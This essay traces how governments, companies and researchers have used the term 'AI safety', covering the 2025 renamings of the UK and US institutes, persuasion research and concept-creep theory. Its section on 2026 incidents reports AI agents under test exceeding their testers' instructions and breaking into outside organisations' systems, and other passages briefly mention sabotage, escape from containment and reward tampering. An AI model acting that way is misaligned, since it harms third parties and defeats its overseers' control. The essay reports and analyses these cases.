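In 2025, the year OpenAI added emotional reliance to its safety tests, the British and American governments removed "safety" from the names of the institutes they had set up after ChatGPT's release. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June.

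### Britain chooses "security"

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the British institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference. According to the UK government's press release of 14 February 2025, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the name reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", though Kyle also said its work "won't change".

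Ten days later, Kyle (2025) gave his reasons in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body, and that Britain could not benefit from AI without mitigating its risks. His department was dealing with bias in other ways, including through a funding competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He also asked MPs to consider that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

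With that last point, Kyle stretched "security" beyond its engineering sense. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) separates the two words by whether harm is intended, as engineers do, and places bias, misaligned goals and extinction under safety. By its definitions, a model that escapes its operators' control without anyone attacking it is a safety problem, but the renamed institute studies it as a security problem. British officials had defined "AI security" in 2023 as protecting AI systems from attack, but by 2025 they were using "security" to mean protecting citizens from criminals, hostile states and possibly the AI itself.

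Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the government had promised to tackle a range of social harms through its AI institute and might now leave no one to do it. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. Kyle's letter only partly answers his objection, because a funding competition can pay for better tools but does not make anyone responsible for finding biased systems already in use.

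Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, feared instead that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would lead to AI being approved for military use before it was ready. She wanted evaluators insulated from partnerships with industry. The press release announcing the UK AI Safety Institute's new name also announced an agreement between the government and Anthropic, whose models the institute tests.

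*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that ministers changed the institute's scope for political rather than technical reasons. They probably did, but ministers had also chosen the broad definition in 2023, and no technical finding could have settled whether it should include discrimination. The stronger complaint is that the institute has no basis in legislation, so a minister can redefine its job without asking Parliament.

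### The American institute and its partners

The American change began with a revised agreement that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the US institute, sent to the outside organisations it worked with. Wired reported the revision in March 2025, in an article carried by EMEA Tribune as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. The new agreement no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills NIST expected of members. It asked them instead to prioritise "reducing ideological bias", and it dropped work on tracing the origin of content and labelling synthetic content.

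Wired's report shows that NIST deleted the words from its own agreement. Some retellings claimed that the government had told partners to remove the terms themselves, but the report doesn't show that NIST banned partners from using them or from studying fairness. One named partner, Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI, supported Wired's account and said the changes came "pretty much" straight from the White House. *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) relied on Wired for the news, so it isn't independent confirmation. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) separately reported that the order to remove "ideological bias" had begun to reach NIST's scientists and partners. Wired cautioned that the wording might have little effect on most researchers' work.

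The US Department of Commerce renamed the institute CAISI on 3 June. In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and promised that these would no longer limit innovators. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with companies and test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for hidden flaws in rival countries' systems, resist "burdensome" foreign regulation and help America dominate international standards. The statement uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name.

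A year earlier the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had called safety "essential to fueling breakthrough technological innovation" when NIST announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Lutnick treated safety and innovation as opposed, or at least treated the previous administration's version of safety as an obstacle. Vice President JD Vance had put the same view more bluntly at the Paris summit in February, when he said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Kyle talked of growth two days after the summit, and Fortune (2025) described his message as very similar to Vance's. Britain and the United States had both refused to sign the summit's declaration.

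The table compares what the two bodies set out to cover.

| Subject | UK institute before the change | UK institute after the change | CAISI at its launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Tested | Tested | Named as its focus |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Within its general remit on crime | New criminal misuse team | Not named |
| Loss of control | Tested | Tested, with more research on remedies | Not named |
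| Persuasion and emotional attachment | Under effects on society | A research area of its own | Only "malign foreign influence" from rivals' systems |
| Discrimination | Among its planned tests | Not a focus | Not named |

Observers disagreed about how much the American change mattered. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, which MacKenzie wrote for an advocacy group, welcomed it as the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) thought it marked a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition. MacKenzie is right about tests for weapons and cyberattacks, which continued. Carvao is more accurate about the rest, since Lutnick gave the centre a commercial and diplomatic role that falls outside safety in the engineering sense.

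### "Woke AI"

Krueger, the former research director at the British institute, thinks the main problem with the phrase "AI safety" today is that people have conflated it with "wokeness". In his view, the Trump administration and technology interests use that association to dismiss widely held fears about unemployment, autonomous weapons and extinction. He thinks developers made this easier by making racial and gender bias major targets of their early safety work on language models. He also attributes some of the rebranding as "AI security" to the association, though he isn't sure how well the tactic has worked.

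In 2024, some advocates feared the label "woke AI". In July 2025, the White House used it in the title of a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which accompanied an order barring federal agencies from buying chatbots with partisan bias. According to WBHM's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies*, the order described diversity programmes and critical race theory as "an existential threat to reliable AI". The administration also planned to delete references to diversity, climate change and misinformation from federal guidelines on AI safety.

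Trump's officials still presented safety as a good thing in other contexts. In the same fact sheet, they boasted of restoring "excellence and safety" to the agency that regulates aviation. They also still treated bias as a problem, but redefined it as political slant in a model's answers. The earlier agreement had encouraged researchers to look for discrimination against groups of people.

Smith argues that calling research on fairness "ideological" is itself ideological, because much of it measures how well a product works. She and her colleagues compared ChatGPT's replies to ten varieties of English. For varieties other than standard American and British English, the replies showed 9 per cent less comprehension and 25 per cent more demeaning content. In another of her studies, women appeared in only 16 per cent of the images that models produced of financial analysts, although they hold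 about 44 per cent of those jobs in the United States. A conservative could accept these figures and still disagree about whether an image generator should reproduce the real proportion. The comprehension results are harder to dismiss, because misunderstanding some users is a flaw in a chatbot whatever one's politics.

Krueger's account explains less about Britain. Kyle belonged to a Labour government and never called bias research ideological. He paired bias with freedom of speech, as American critics of content moderation do, and he spoke in the same week as Vance, but neither fact proves he was trying to please Washington. The remit he gave the institute still included the risk Krueger cares most about.

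### Whether the British institute's work changed

Ian Hogarth, the chair of the British institute, said at the renaming that its focus had been on security "from the start". That is hard to reconcile with the prime minister's promise in 2023 that it would examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, but it describes what the institute published almost accurately. The blog of AISI (the abbreviation fits both names) has 25 posts from the year before the change and about 70 from between the change and late October 2026, and none of their titles or summaries mentions bias, discrimination or fairness. Summaries leave things out, so some posts may still cover bias, but work on it was never prominent.

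AISI's work on other effects on society grew. In November 2024, it had listed "the impacts on society" as one of its five kinds of test. AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, split this subject into two of its six areas of risk. The first, "societal resilience", was new that year and covers overreliance on AI, disruption to jobs and unstable markets. The second, "human influence", includes one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots and whether advice from AI improves or harms people's wellbeing. When AISI introduced its resilience team, it cited chatbots that had influenced young people towards self-harm. An AISI report in December 2025 found that users described anxiety, depression and disturbed sleep when companion chatbots stopped working, according to Tech World BD's *One in three use AI for emotional support*.

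The researchers also kept using the methods of safety engineering. The agenda adopts fault trees and STPA, a method Leveson helped develop, to map how autonomous systems might cause harm. The institute still works on safety cases.

The clearest evidence of continuity is a June 2026 study of persuasion, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In February 2024, *Third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024) announced that the Oxford neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield would lead the institute's work on societal impacts. He is an author of the study, as are four others with posts at the institute. The study comprised four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a person for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers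 compared the change in ratings with that of people who had chatted about something neutral.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | Further points gained by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

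The debaters included four world champions, who chose the topics and could win up to £1,000. Before the second experiment, they practised against the AI that had beaten them. They tied with it only when the researchers limited it to human speed and to replies of about 50 words instead of nearly 300, which suggests that its advantage came from how much information it could supply. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

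Persuasion is better understood as a hazard than as a harm, since nobody was harmed in these experiments and a donation to a children's charity is no loss to society. Hackenburg and colleagues mention scams, disinformation, elections that depend on who has the best model, and a misaligned system that wins over its human auditors. Scams and disinformation fit the institute's new name. The concern about elections fits the broad meaning of safety that Lazar and Nelson wanted, and the concern about a misaligned system belongs to the movement that began with Yudkowsky.

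Kyle was mostly right that the work would not change. The institute gave up its commitment to study discrimination, but that commitment had produced little visible research, and the institute expanded its work on most other harms. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) cites the two renamings and the titles of the international summits, which went from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in Delhi, as signs that governments were retreating from checking models for catastrophic risk before release. That describes the public language better than it describes the British institute, which spent 2026 testing new models for cyberattacks, sabotage and escape from containment.

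American officials dropped the word again on 29 May 2026, when NIST renamed its AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium. The group of more than 280 organisations now has innovation and adoption as its aims. Two of its six task groups still cover old concerns. One has "bias effects" in its title and will work on misinformation, though to help intelligence analysts, and the other covers chemical and biological security. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* points out that NIST never published records of the consortium's earlier work, so it is difficult to say how far that work has changed.

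Academic AI safety researchers were paying little attention to discrimination well before either government changed a name. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total and overtook ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Silva concludes that the field treats racial harm as bias and other people's deaths as catastrophe. The count partly reflects the method. Each paper could have only one label, and the instructions assigned discrimination to ethics and catastrophic risk to safety, so a paper on a racist safety filter would probably have counted as ethics. Silva's survey of companies' safety policies, which avoids this problem, found that most set no threshold for discriminatory harm, with NVIDIA's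 and Cohere's as exceptions.

### Where the broad meaning survived

The word kept its place in the title of the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at Bletchley and Yoshua Bengio chairs. As Lin and colleagues note, the 2025 edition defined safety to include keeping AI from "being used for nefarious purposes", which engineers would assign to security. The 2026 edition, published that February with the renamed British institute as its secretariat, groups the risks of general-purpose AI under three headings:

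- *Malicious use* covers crime involving AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- *Malfunctions* covers unreliable systems and loss of control.
- *Systemic risks* covers effects on jobs and on human autonomy, including dependence on AI companions.

The 2026 edition still lists risks to jobs and autonomy, which are far from the engineering baseline, but its list is shorter than it used to be. According to techUK (2024), the 2024 interim report counted bias among malfunctions, and privacy, copyright and environmental damage among systemic risks. None of these has its own section in the 2026 edition, which concentrates on risks from the most capable systems. Bengio's experts did not object to the word "safety", but they too gave less space to discrimination.

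The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a chapter titled "Safety and Security" that applies to the most capable models. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign must always assess four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other serious risks, and the chapter's many suggested considerations include public mental health and non-discrimination. "Security" in this chapter mainly means protecting the model from theft.

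The chapter is also closer to engineering practice than anything British officials wrote in 2023, because it requires a decision about acceptable risk. A company must set its criteria in advance, leave a margin for error, and hold the model back if the risk is too high. But the company chooses its own criteria, whereas HSE sets the limits for the factory with the robot cell. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign the code.

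The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which makes the argument over the two names hard to state in Chinese. Speakers use it for food safety, safety at work and national security. A translator explaining that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 has to add something to show that the name changed. When Chinese officials signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI *anquan*, they did not have to choose between preventing accidents and protecting the state.

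China's national committee for cybersecurity standards published its *AI Safety Governance Framework* in 2024 and a second version in September 2025. The framework covers flaws in the technology, such as opaque or discriminatory algorithms and poisoned data, and dangers in its use, such as cyberattacks, weapons and false information that threatens political stability. The second version gives more attention to wider effects, including lost jobs, emotional dependence on humanlike chatbots and loss of human control. The framework includes almost every harm that Western writers have disagreed about including under "safety". It also includes protecting the government from its critics, which Western advocates of a broad definition would not accept as safety.

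### What to call the incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute went beyond their testers' instructions and acted against outside organisations' systems, which nobody at the three organisations had wanted.

The organisations involved used the word "safety" less often than journalists and American regulators did. OpenAI called its August account of the largest case an "incident technical report", which does not assign the case to any field. Anthropic announced its response that month under the title *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. AISI first described its own case as "unsanctioned agent behaviour", then wrote about building a "more secure environment" for its tests, and in October published an investigation of the "alignment failures" involved. Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its "safety rules", and in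 September that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic "over AI safety". Other reports referred to hacking or a rogue AI.

Lin and colleagues' test of intent does not clearly classify this event. For the organisation whose systems the agents entered, it was a security breach, and staff had to respond as they would to a human intruder. For the developer, it was an accident in Amodei and colleagues' sense. "Alignment" describes the suspected cause, which is that an agent pursued its goal in a way its developers did not want. Choosing a single label would mean deciding whether an AI agent can have hostile intent. The people repairing the damage could leave that question open, because they needed better containment, better monitoring and models that stay within their instructions whatever the answer.

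These events led the American government to take up the subject again, though not under the name "safety". On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Its terms come from corporate accounting rather than safety engineering, and an auditor can check that a company followed its own controls without judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The news agency MercoPress nevertheless called it an "artificial intelligence safety accord" in its headline.

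Days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, whose own statement called it an AI dialogue. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". The administration, which had mocked hand-wringing about safety, was now organising its policy around the kind of machine that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had warned about, though neither name used the word "safety".

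Some American states kept the word. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses "safety" mainly for catastrophic risks from the largest models, which would not include a biased hiring tool.

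## Whether concept creep explains the change

New York's lawmakers use "safety" mainly for catastrophes, while OpenAI's safety tests check whether people become too attached to a chatbot. Fearnley and Habli think one process produced both uses. They argue that "safety" started with a fairly narrow engineering meaning and gradually came to cover other harms, as the meaning of "bullying" widened in psychology.

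### Fearnley and Habli's argument

To show that a word has widened, you have to say what it meant before, so Fearnley and Habli use the engineering definition of safety as their baseline. Engineers largely agree on this definition, so departures from it are easy to see. Companies also use compliance with standards based on it as evidence that they have met their legal duties.

Against this baseline, they count systemic injustice and existential risk as horizontal creep, because each is a new kind of thing for safety to cover. They argue that engineers treated injustice as a secondary concern, if they considered it at all, and that governments and researchers now place it near the centre. They do not claim that engineers were indifferent to it.

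Fearnley and Habli count mental and emotional wellbeing as vertical creep. Engineers had considered trauma and burnout, and AI researchers now also consider moods, attitudes and emotions. They suggest that concern for vulnerable people did much to lower the threshold. An effect that is mild for most users can be serious for a child or someone already depressed, and a chatbot that adapts to each user may find such weaknesses. The principle is not new, since safety rules for toys already make special allowance for children.

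Fearnley and Habli then offer the development of AI as a cause of the widening. Older systems could do only a limited range of harm. A nuclear power station, for example, followed fixed procedures, had clear boundaries and did one job. Modern AI systems can converse on any subject, adjust to the person they are talking to and reach millions of people at once. They also produce new things, such as deepfakes, and people needed a way to talk about the dangers. In their introduction, Fearnley and Habli call the development of AI one driver among others, but they later call the widening a "direct consequence" of it, which is a much stronger claim and harder to defend.

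They aim to map the change and decline to say whether it is good or bad. They follow Haslam in treating concept creep as a mixed blessing, though they describe particular drawbacks and benefits. They also regard the boundaries of "safety" as political, since these affect which research gets funded and who regulates whom.

### What makes concepts creep

Haslam's *Concept Creep* (2016) examined six concepts: abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. All six concern harm, so he looked for a cause common to all of them. He proposed that Western societies had become more sensitive to harm, partly because of a liberal moral agenda.

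He also considered whether people began to use the old words for milder cases because severe harm had become rarer. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) gives the example of "racism", which came to include subtler prejudice as violent bigotry declined. David Levari and colleagues demonstrated a similar effect in 2018 by asking people to pick out the blue dots from a series of blue and purple ones. When blue dots became rarer, people started calling some of the purple ones blue.

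Scarcity of harm is a poor explanation for the change in AI. There is no sign that AI systems did less harm in 2025 than in 2015, and the lawsuits and incidents suggest the opposite. Sensitivity to harm is a more plausible explanation, at least for wellbeing and injustice. Haslam, Tse and De Deyne report that people who define bullying broadly also tend to define trauma and prejudice broadly, and are more likely to be liberal and empathic. If the same disposition lies behind the broad meaning of AI safety, people who favor that meaning should define bullying broadly too. Sensitivity to harm would not explain the concern with extinction, because people can object to everyone dying without being sensitive to minor harms.

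Haslam, Tse and De Deyne contrast concept creep with *psychiatrization*, the growing reach of psychiatry into ordinary life. Scholars of psychiatrization look for causes in institutions, such as the medical professions, drug companies, insurers and patients' organisations. The history of "AI safety" is similar in many ways, because governments, companies, donors and moderation teams all had practical reasons to use "safety" in their own way, regardless of changes in the wider culture.

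Applying the theory to "safety" also takes an extra step, because the word means the absence of harm, and it is the list of harms that has grown. When the meaning of "bullying" widens, more acts count as bullying, but a longer list of harms means that fewer systems count as safe, even as the field called "safety" grows. For example, a hiring tool that rejects qualified women is safe under the engineering definition but unsafe under the British government's 2023 definition.

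Fearnley and Habli cite a 2019 study as having made clear that the theory of concept creep extends to desirable things such as care, compassion and safety. But the study's conclusion only names "safety" as a concept that researchers should test. A later finding that "empathy" has broadened is better evidence that the theory extends to desirable things.

### How psychologists measure a word's breadth

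*Evaluation of Semantic Change of Harm-Related Concepts in Psychology*, by Vylomova, Murphy and Haslam (2019), was the first study to test for concept creep in a large collection of texts. They tracked five words from the 1980s to the 2010s in 871,340 abstracts from 875 psychology journals.

The method relies on the idea that a word with a broad meaning turns up in varied company. A program first gave each word in the collection a list of 200 numbers, calculated so that words from similar abstracts have similar lists. For each decade, the researchers picked 50 occurrences of a word such as "trauma" at random. For each occurrence, they averaged the lists of the words around it. They then compared every pair of occurrences by *cosine similarity*:

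similarity of a and b = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the lists, so that only their direction matters. Suppose that there were just two numbers, one for words about machinery and one for words about feelings. A sentence about the guard on a press might score (5, 0), and one about an operator's distress after an accident might score (3, 4). Both lists have a length of 5, so the similarity is:

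(5 × 3 + 0 × 4) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.6

Two sentences with the same mix of subjects would score 1, and two with nothing in common would score 0. A lower average over all pairs means the word has a broader meaning.

The meanings of "addiction", "bullying" and "harassment" had broadened since the 1990s, while "trauma" had stayed about as broad and "prejudice" had narrowed somewhat. A method designed to detect concept creep therefore confirmed it for three of the five words that Haslam's theory predicted would broaden. "Trauma" had also become much more common without becoming broader, so a word's frequency is not a reliable measure of its breadth. The sharp rise in newspaper mentions of "AI safety" after ChatGPT's release is therefore not evidence of concept creep.

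In *Semantic changes in harm-related concepts in English*, Vylomova and Haslam (2021) studied about 250,000 general texts, including fiction, newspapers and television scripts, as well as psychology abstracts. Changes in meaning were clearer in psychology than in the general texts, and they did not always go in one direction. In the psychology abstracts, "bullying" broadened between the 1990s and the 2000s, then narrowed in the 2010s.

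Use alongside a wider variety of words indicates horizontal creep, but researchers also have to measure severity to detect vertical creep. Baes, Vylomova and colleagues measured it in abstracts from 1970 to 2017 for *The semantic inflation of "trauma" in psychology*, and found that psychologists had come to use "trauma" in less severe contexts. Baes, Haslam and Vylomova (2024) separate a word's breadth from its intensity in *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications*, and measure intensity partly by how emotionally arousing the neighbouring words are.

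Official definitions do not always broaden when everyday usage does. Haslam, Tse and De Deyne describe an analysis of studies in which clinicians diagnosed the same people using successive editions of the American manual of mental disorders. It found that the criteria did not loosen overall between 1980 and 2013, though those for autism and some other conditions did. Similarly, officials defined AI safety very broadly in speeches but listed the harms separately when they wrote laws.

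Nobody appears to have published such a measurement for "safety" or "AI safety". "AI safety" would be difficult to study over a long period because it was very rare before 2011, and Vylomova and Haslam wanted 50 occurrences of a word in each decade and accepted no fewer than 20. "Safety" alone is common enough, but a study of it would include unrelated uses, such as those about road signs, food labels and safety pins.

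Fearnley and Habli rely instead on quotations, which show that somebody used the word in a certain way, but not how common that use was or when it began. The AI texts they quote as evidence all date from 2020 or later, so they have no earlier ones for comparison. Haslam also began with case studies, and measurements followed three years later. But those measurements did not support every case, so measurement might not confirm concept creep in "safety" either.

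### Comparing fields instead of dates

Haslam could compare psychologists' earlier and later definitions of bullying, which were narrower in the 1970s, but Fearnley and Habli compare engineers with people who write about AI. They partly concede this in their first footnote, where they explain that they consider both change over time and the shift in context from safety in general to AI safety.

The difference matters because, within AI, events did not follow the order their account suggests. People worried about extinction were using "AI safety", or a very similar phrase, by 2011. Varshney brought the engineers' definition into machine learning in 2016. Weld and Etzioni did not use the phrase, but they had worried about ordinary accidents as early as 1994, so extinction was not the original concern of everyone who wanted safe AI.

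Fearnley and Habli define horizontal creep to include using a concept in an entirely new context, so the move from factories to AI could itself count. This explanation fits Varshney well, since he took engineers' definition of safety and extended it to loans and prison sentences. It fits extinction less well. Yampolskiy borrowed the words "safety engineering" in 2011, but he and others had already been discussing their fear of superintelligent machines for years under the name of "friendly" AI. They applied an engineering term to a fear they already had, which is different from an engineering concept slowly expanding to cover new harms.

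Engineers were also changing their definition of safety. ISO and IEC had included the environment in their guide by 1999, and in 2018 the main workplace safety standard included harm to a person's mental condition. Fearnley and Habli accept that conceptions of safety shift as systems become more complex, and that engineers increasingly recognise environmental damage, but they do not ask how much of the shift happened without AI. The workplace standard came out four years before ChatGPT, so chatbots cannot be the reason it covers mental health.

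The amount of creep also depends on the starting date, because the baseline itself moved. An AI policy that mentions pollution widens the meaning of safety compared with the ISO/IEC guide of 1990, but not compared with the 1999 edition. Injustice is a difficult case because Fearnley and Habli put it at the edge of the old concept rather than outside it. If the old concept already included it, part of the change was that people paid more attention to it, which is weaker evidence of creep than a change of meaning.

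### Extinction as a stronger meaning

Vertical creep extends a concept from severe cases to milder ones, whereas extinction is a more severe case. It is also hard to see extinction as a new kind of harm, because every version of the engineering definition counts a death as a harm, and extinction would be eight billion deaths.

Linguists call this kind of change, from a weaker to a stronger meaning, *litotes*. Vylomova and Haslam give the example of an old Germanic verb for making someone suffer, which became the Old English verb for killing. They call the reverse *hyperbole*, as when a Latin verb for striking with thunder gave English "astonish". Vertical creep resembles hyperbole because in both cases people start to use a strong word for weaker things. Haslam's theory has no term for the opposite of vertical creep, because the words he studied were mostly shifting towards weaker meanings.

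Fearnley and Habli reply that existential risk includes not just extinction but also the loss of human agency and autonomy, and of humanity's capacity to create value and meaning. They quote the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who feared that people might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. On this view, existential risk is a new kind of harm.

The reply succeeds for outcomes like Bostrom's shriek, in which people survive but lose control of their future. It fails for extinction, which the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic warned about in 2023. Fearnley and Habli also describe existential risks as speculative and long-term, but differences in evidence and timing do not change the kind of harm. For example, a bridge that might collapse in a century threatens the same harm as one that might collapse tomorrow.

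Some people have also narrowed the word. If "AI safety" refers only to catastrophes, a robot that kills one worker is outside the field, though for an engineer it is the standard case. Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Have the concepts of 'anxiety' and 'depression' been normalized or pathologized?*, note that dropping the less severe cases counts as contraction under Haslam's definition. Someone who applies "safety" to humanity's lost potential but not to ordinary accidents has therefore both widened and narrowed the word, and "creep" describes only the widening.

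### Other possible causes

If AI's development caused the widening, new harms should have appeared before the meaning widened. Emotional dependence followed that order. Users became attached to chatbots, researchers and parents noticed, and developers then began testing for it. But people feared extinction from AI decades before anyone had built a system that could converse.

Discrimination is a mixed case, because modern systems can spread it much further, but the biggest change has been in what people call it. In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applicants with a simple program that copied the past decisions of human selectors. It marked down women and people with non-European names, and in 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality found the school guilty of discrimination. The program did much the same harm as Amazon's hiring tool, without any of the abilities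 that Fearnley and Habli emphasise, but hardly anyone called it a safety problem.

Several other causes are possible, and each would leave different traces.

| Possible cause | What one would expect to find | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| New abilities of AI systems | Harms appear first, and the word widens afterwards | Fits dependence on chatbots, but not extinction |
| Greater sensitivity to harm | "Safety" widens in fields without AI too | Fits the newer standards for safety at work |
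| Methods from content moderation | The word widens first where developers reuse moderators' data and rules | Fits Facebook's chatbot filters |
| Strategic labelling | People discuss which label will help them, or change the label but not the work | Krueger's account, but no documents from the time |
| Official mandates | Usage follows the mandate, and changes back when the mandate does | Fits Britain in 2023 and 2025 |

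The British case is the most informative, because the government added discrimination to the AI Safety Institute's remit in 2023 and removed it within sixteen months. AI systems had not become less able to discriminate in that time. Changes in the technology may explain why the government added the subject, but they cannot explain why it removed it.

To examine the role of moderation teams, historians could compare a company's early rules for chatbots with its older rules for users' posts, and find out whether the same people wrote both. To test Krueger's claim that people broadened the phrase to make their work respectable, they would need letters or minutes from around 2015. Published papers cannot settle this, because someone who broadened a term to win acceptance would be unlikely to say so in print. Researchers who chose "safety" for tactical reasons might have said so to one another,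 or described the same project differently to different audiences.

More than one of these causes could have contributed. Chatbot developers, for example, may have taken their idea of content safety from moderators but become concerned about dependence because of how their own users behaved. If each new meaning has its own cause, "concept creep" describes the overall pattern without explaining much of it.

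### What researchers publish about AI safety

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) offer more systematic evidence than quotations. They searched the academic databases Web of Science and Scopus for papers on AI or machine learning with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 of these 2,783, leaving out papers that did not focus on AI, had no clear aim of making it safe, or applied only to one narrow use.

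They sorted the papers by the risk each one addressed. From the most common to the least, the eight types were:

- noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled examples in the training data
- lack of monitoring, including systems whose workings nobody can inspect
- misspecified systems, whose designers misunderstood what they were for
- lack of control, including goals that differ from what people want
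- unsafe exploration while a system is learning
- attacks, such as inputs that someone has designed to fool a system
- conditions that change over time
- undesirable behaviour, such as a system that tampers with its own reward

The few papers that deal directly with existential risk fall into the last and smallest group. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that most AI safety research continues traditional safety engineering. They complain that public debate has nevertheless narrowed to existential risk, which may put off researchers who do not share that concern.

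Their count is good evidence that a large body of practical work exists, but weaker evidence of what people mean by "AI safety". They searched for "robust" and "align" as well as "safe", so a paper on wrongly labelled examples could qualify without using the word "safety", if the reviewers judged that it was meant to make AI safe. Much of the largest group is also closer to reliability than to safety, since a model can cope well with noisy data and still do harm. They left out narrow applications, and so may have missed studies of particular machines in particular settings, which a safety engineer would most want to see. They also did not search for "fair" or "bias", so work on discrimination had little chance of appearing.

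Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also left out, as they acknowledge, the online forums where people worried about extinction publish much of their research. Ahmed and colleagues had studied those forums and the organisations around them, and found a field devoted to preventing catastrophe. Each team found the kind of safety research that was common in the sources it studied. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh finished searching on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, so they also missed the period in which governments and chatbot developers did the most to widen the term.

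Their claim that public debate has narrowed has less support than the rest of their paper. They did not measure public debate but cite three papers, one of them by Kasirzadeh herself. Fearnley and Habli cite the same claim as evidence that "safety" has widened to include existential risk. Both accounts can be right only if they describe different things. The total range of meanings may have grown while one group's narrow meaning became the best known.

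### One wider word or several narrow ones

The psychologists' measure would not settle the matter if someone simply applied it to every text about AI. Suppose that engineers always use "safety" in one kind of context and people worried about extinction always use it in another. Two sentences from the same group have a similarity of 1, and two from different groups have a similarity of 0. In the first decade, all 50 sampled sentences come from engineers, so the average similarity is 1. In the second decade, 25 come from each group. The number of possible pairs is:

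50 × 49 ÷ 2 = 1,225

Each group supplies 25 × 24 ÷ 2 = 300 pairs of its own, so 600 pairs score 1 and the other 625 score 0. The average is:

600 ÷ 1,225 ≈ 0.49

The measure has fallen by half because a second group has joined the sample. A drop that large would normally indicate a great deal of broadening, but neither group has changed how it uses the word. To detect creep, researchers would have to calculate the average separately for each group and see whether it falls over time.

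The history of "AI safety" contains both concept creep and separate meanings that happen to share a word. Three of the meanings look separate. Yudkowsky and Albergotti's workplace safety engineers would not recognise each other's subject, and neither side got its meaning by stretching the other's. Content safety came from online platforms.

OpenAI provides a much clearer example of creep. Twelve days after Fearnley and Habli's paper was published, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. The same organisation kept using the word "safety" for the old cases and extended it to a less severe one. If emotional reliance is a new kind of harm rather than a milder one, this is still creep, but horizontal. The British government's 2023 definition is wider still, but the government had no earlier definition to widen.

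A questionnaire could help show whether people working in AI today share one wide meaning of "safety" or use the word in separate senses. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* (McGrath and Haslam, 2020) presents a questionnaire that measures how broadly individuals understand harm. A version for AI could describe a worker crushed by a robot, a woman rejected by a biased hiring tool, a lonely man who talks only to a chatbot, and the extinction of humanity, and ask which of these are matters of AI safety. If the word has one wide meaning, most people in every group should accept most of the cases. If it has split, engineers should choose the crushed worker, people worried about extinction should choose the last case, and few people should choose all four.

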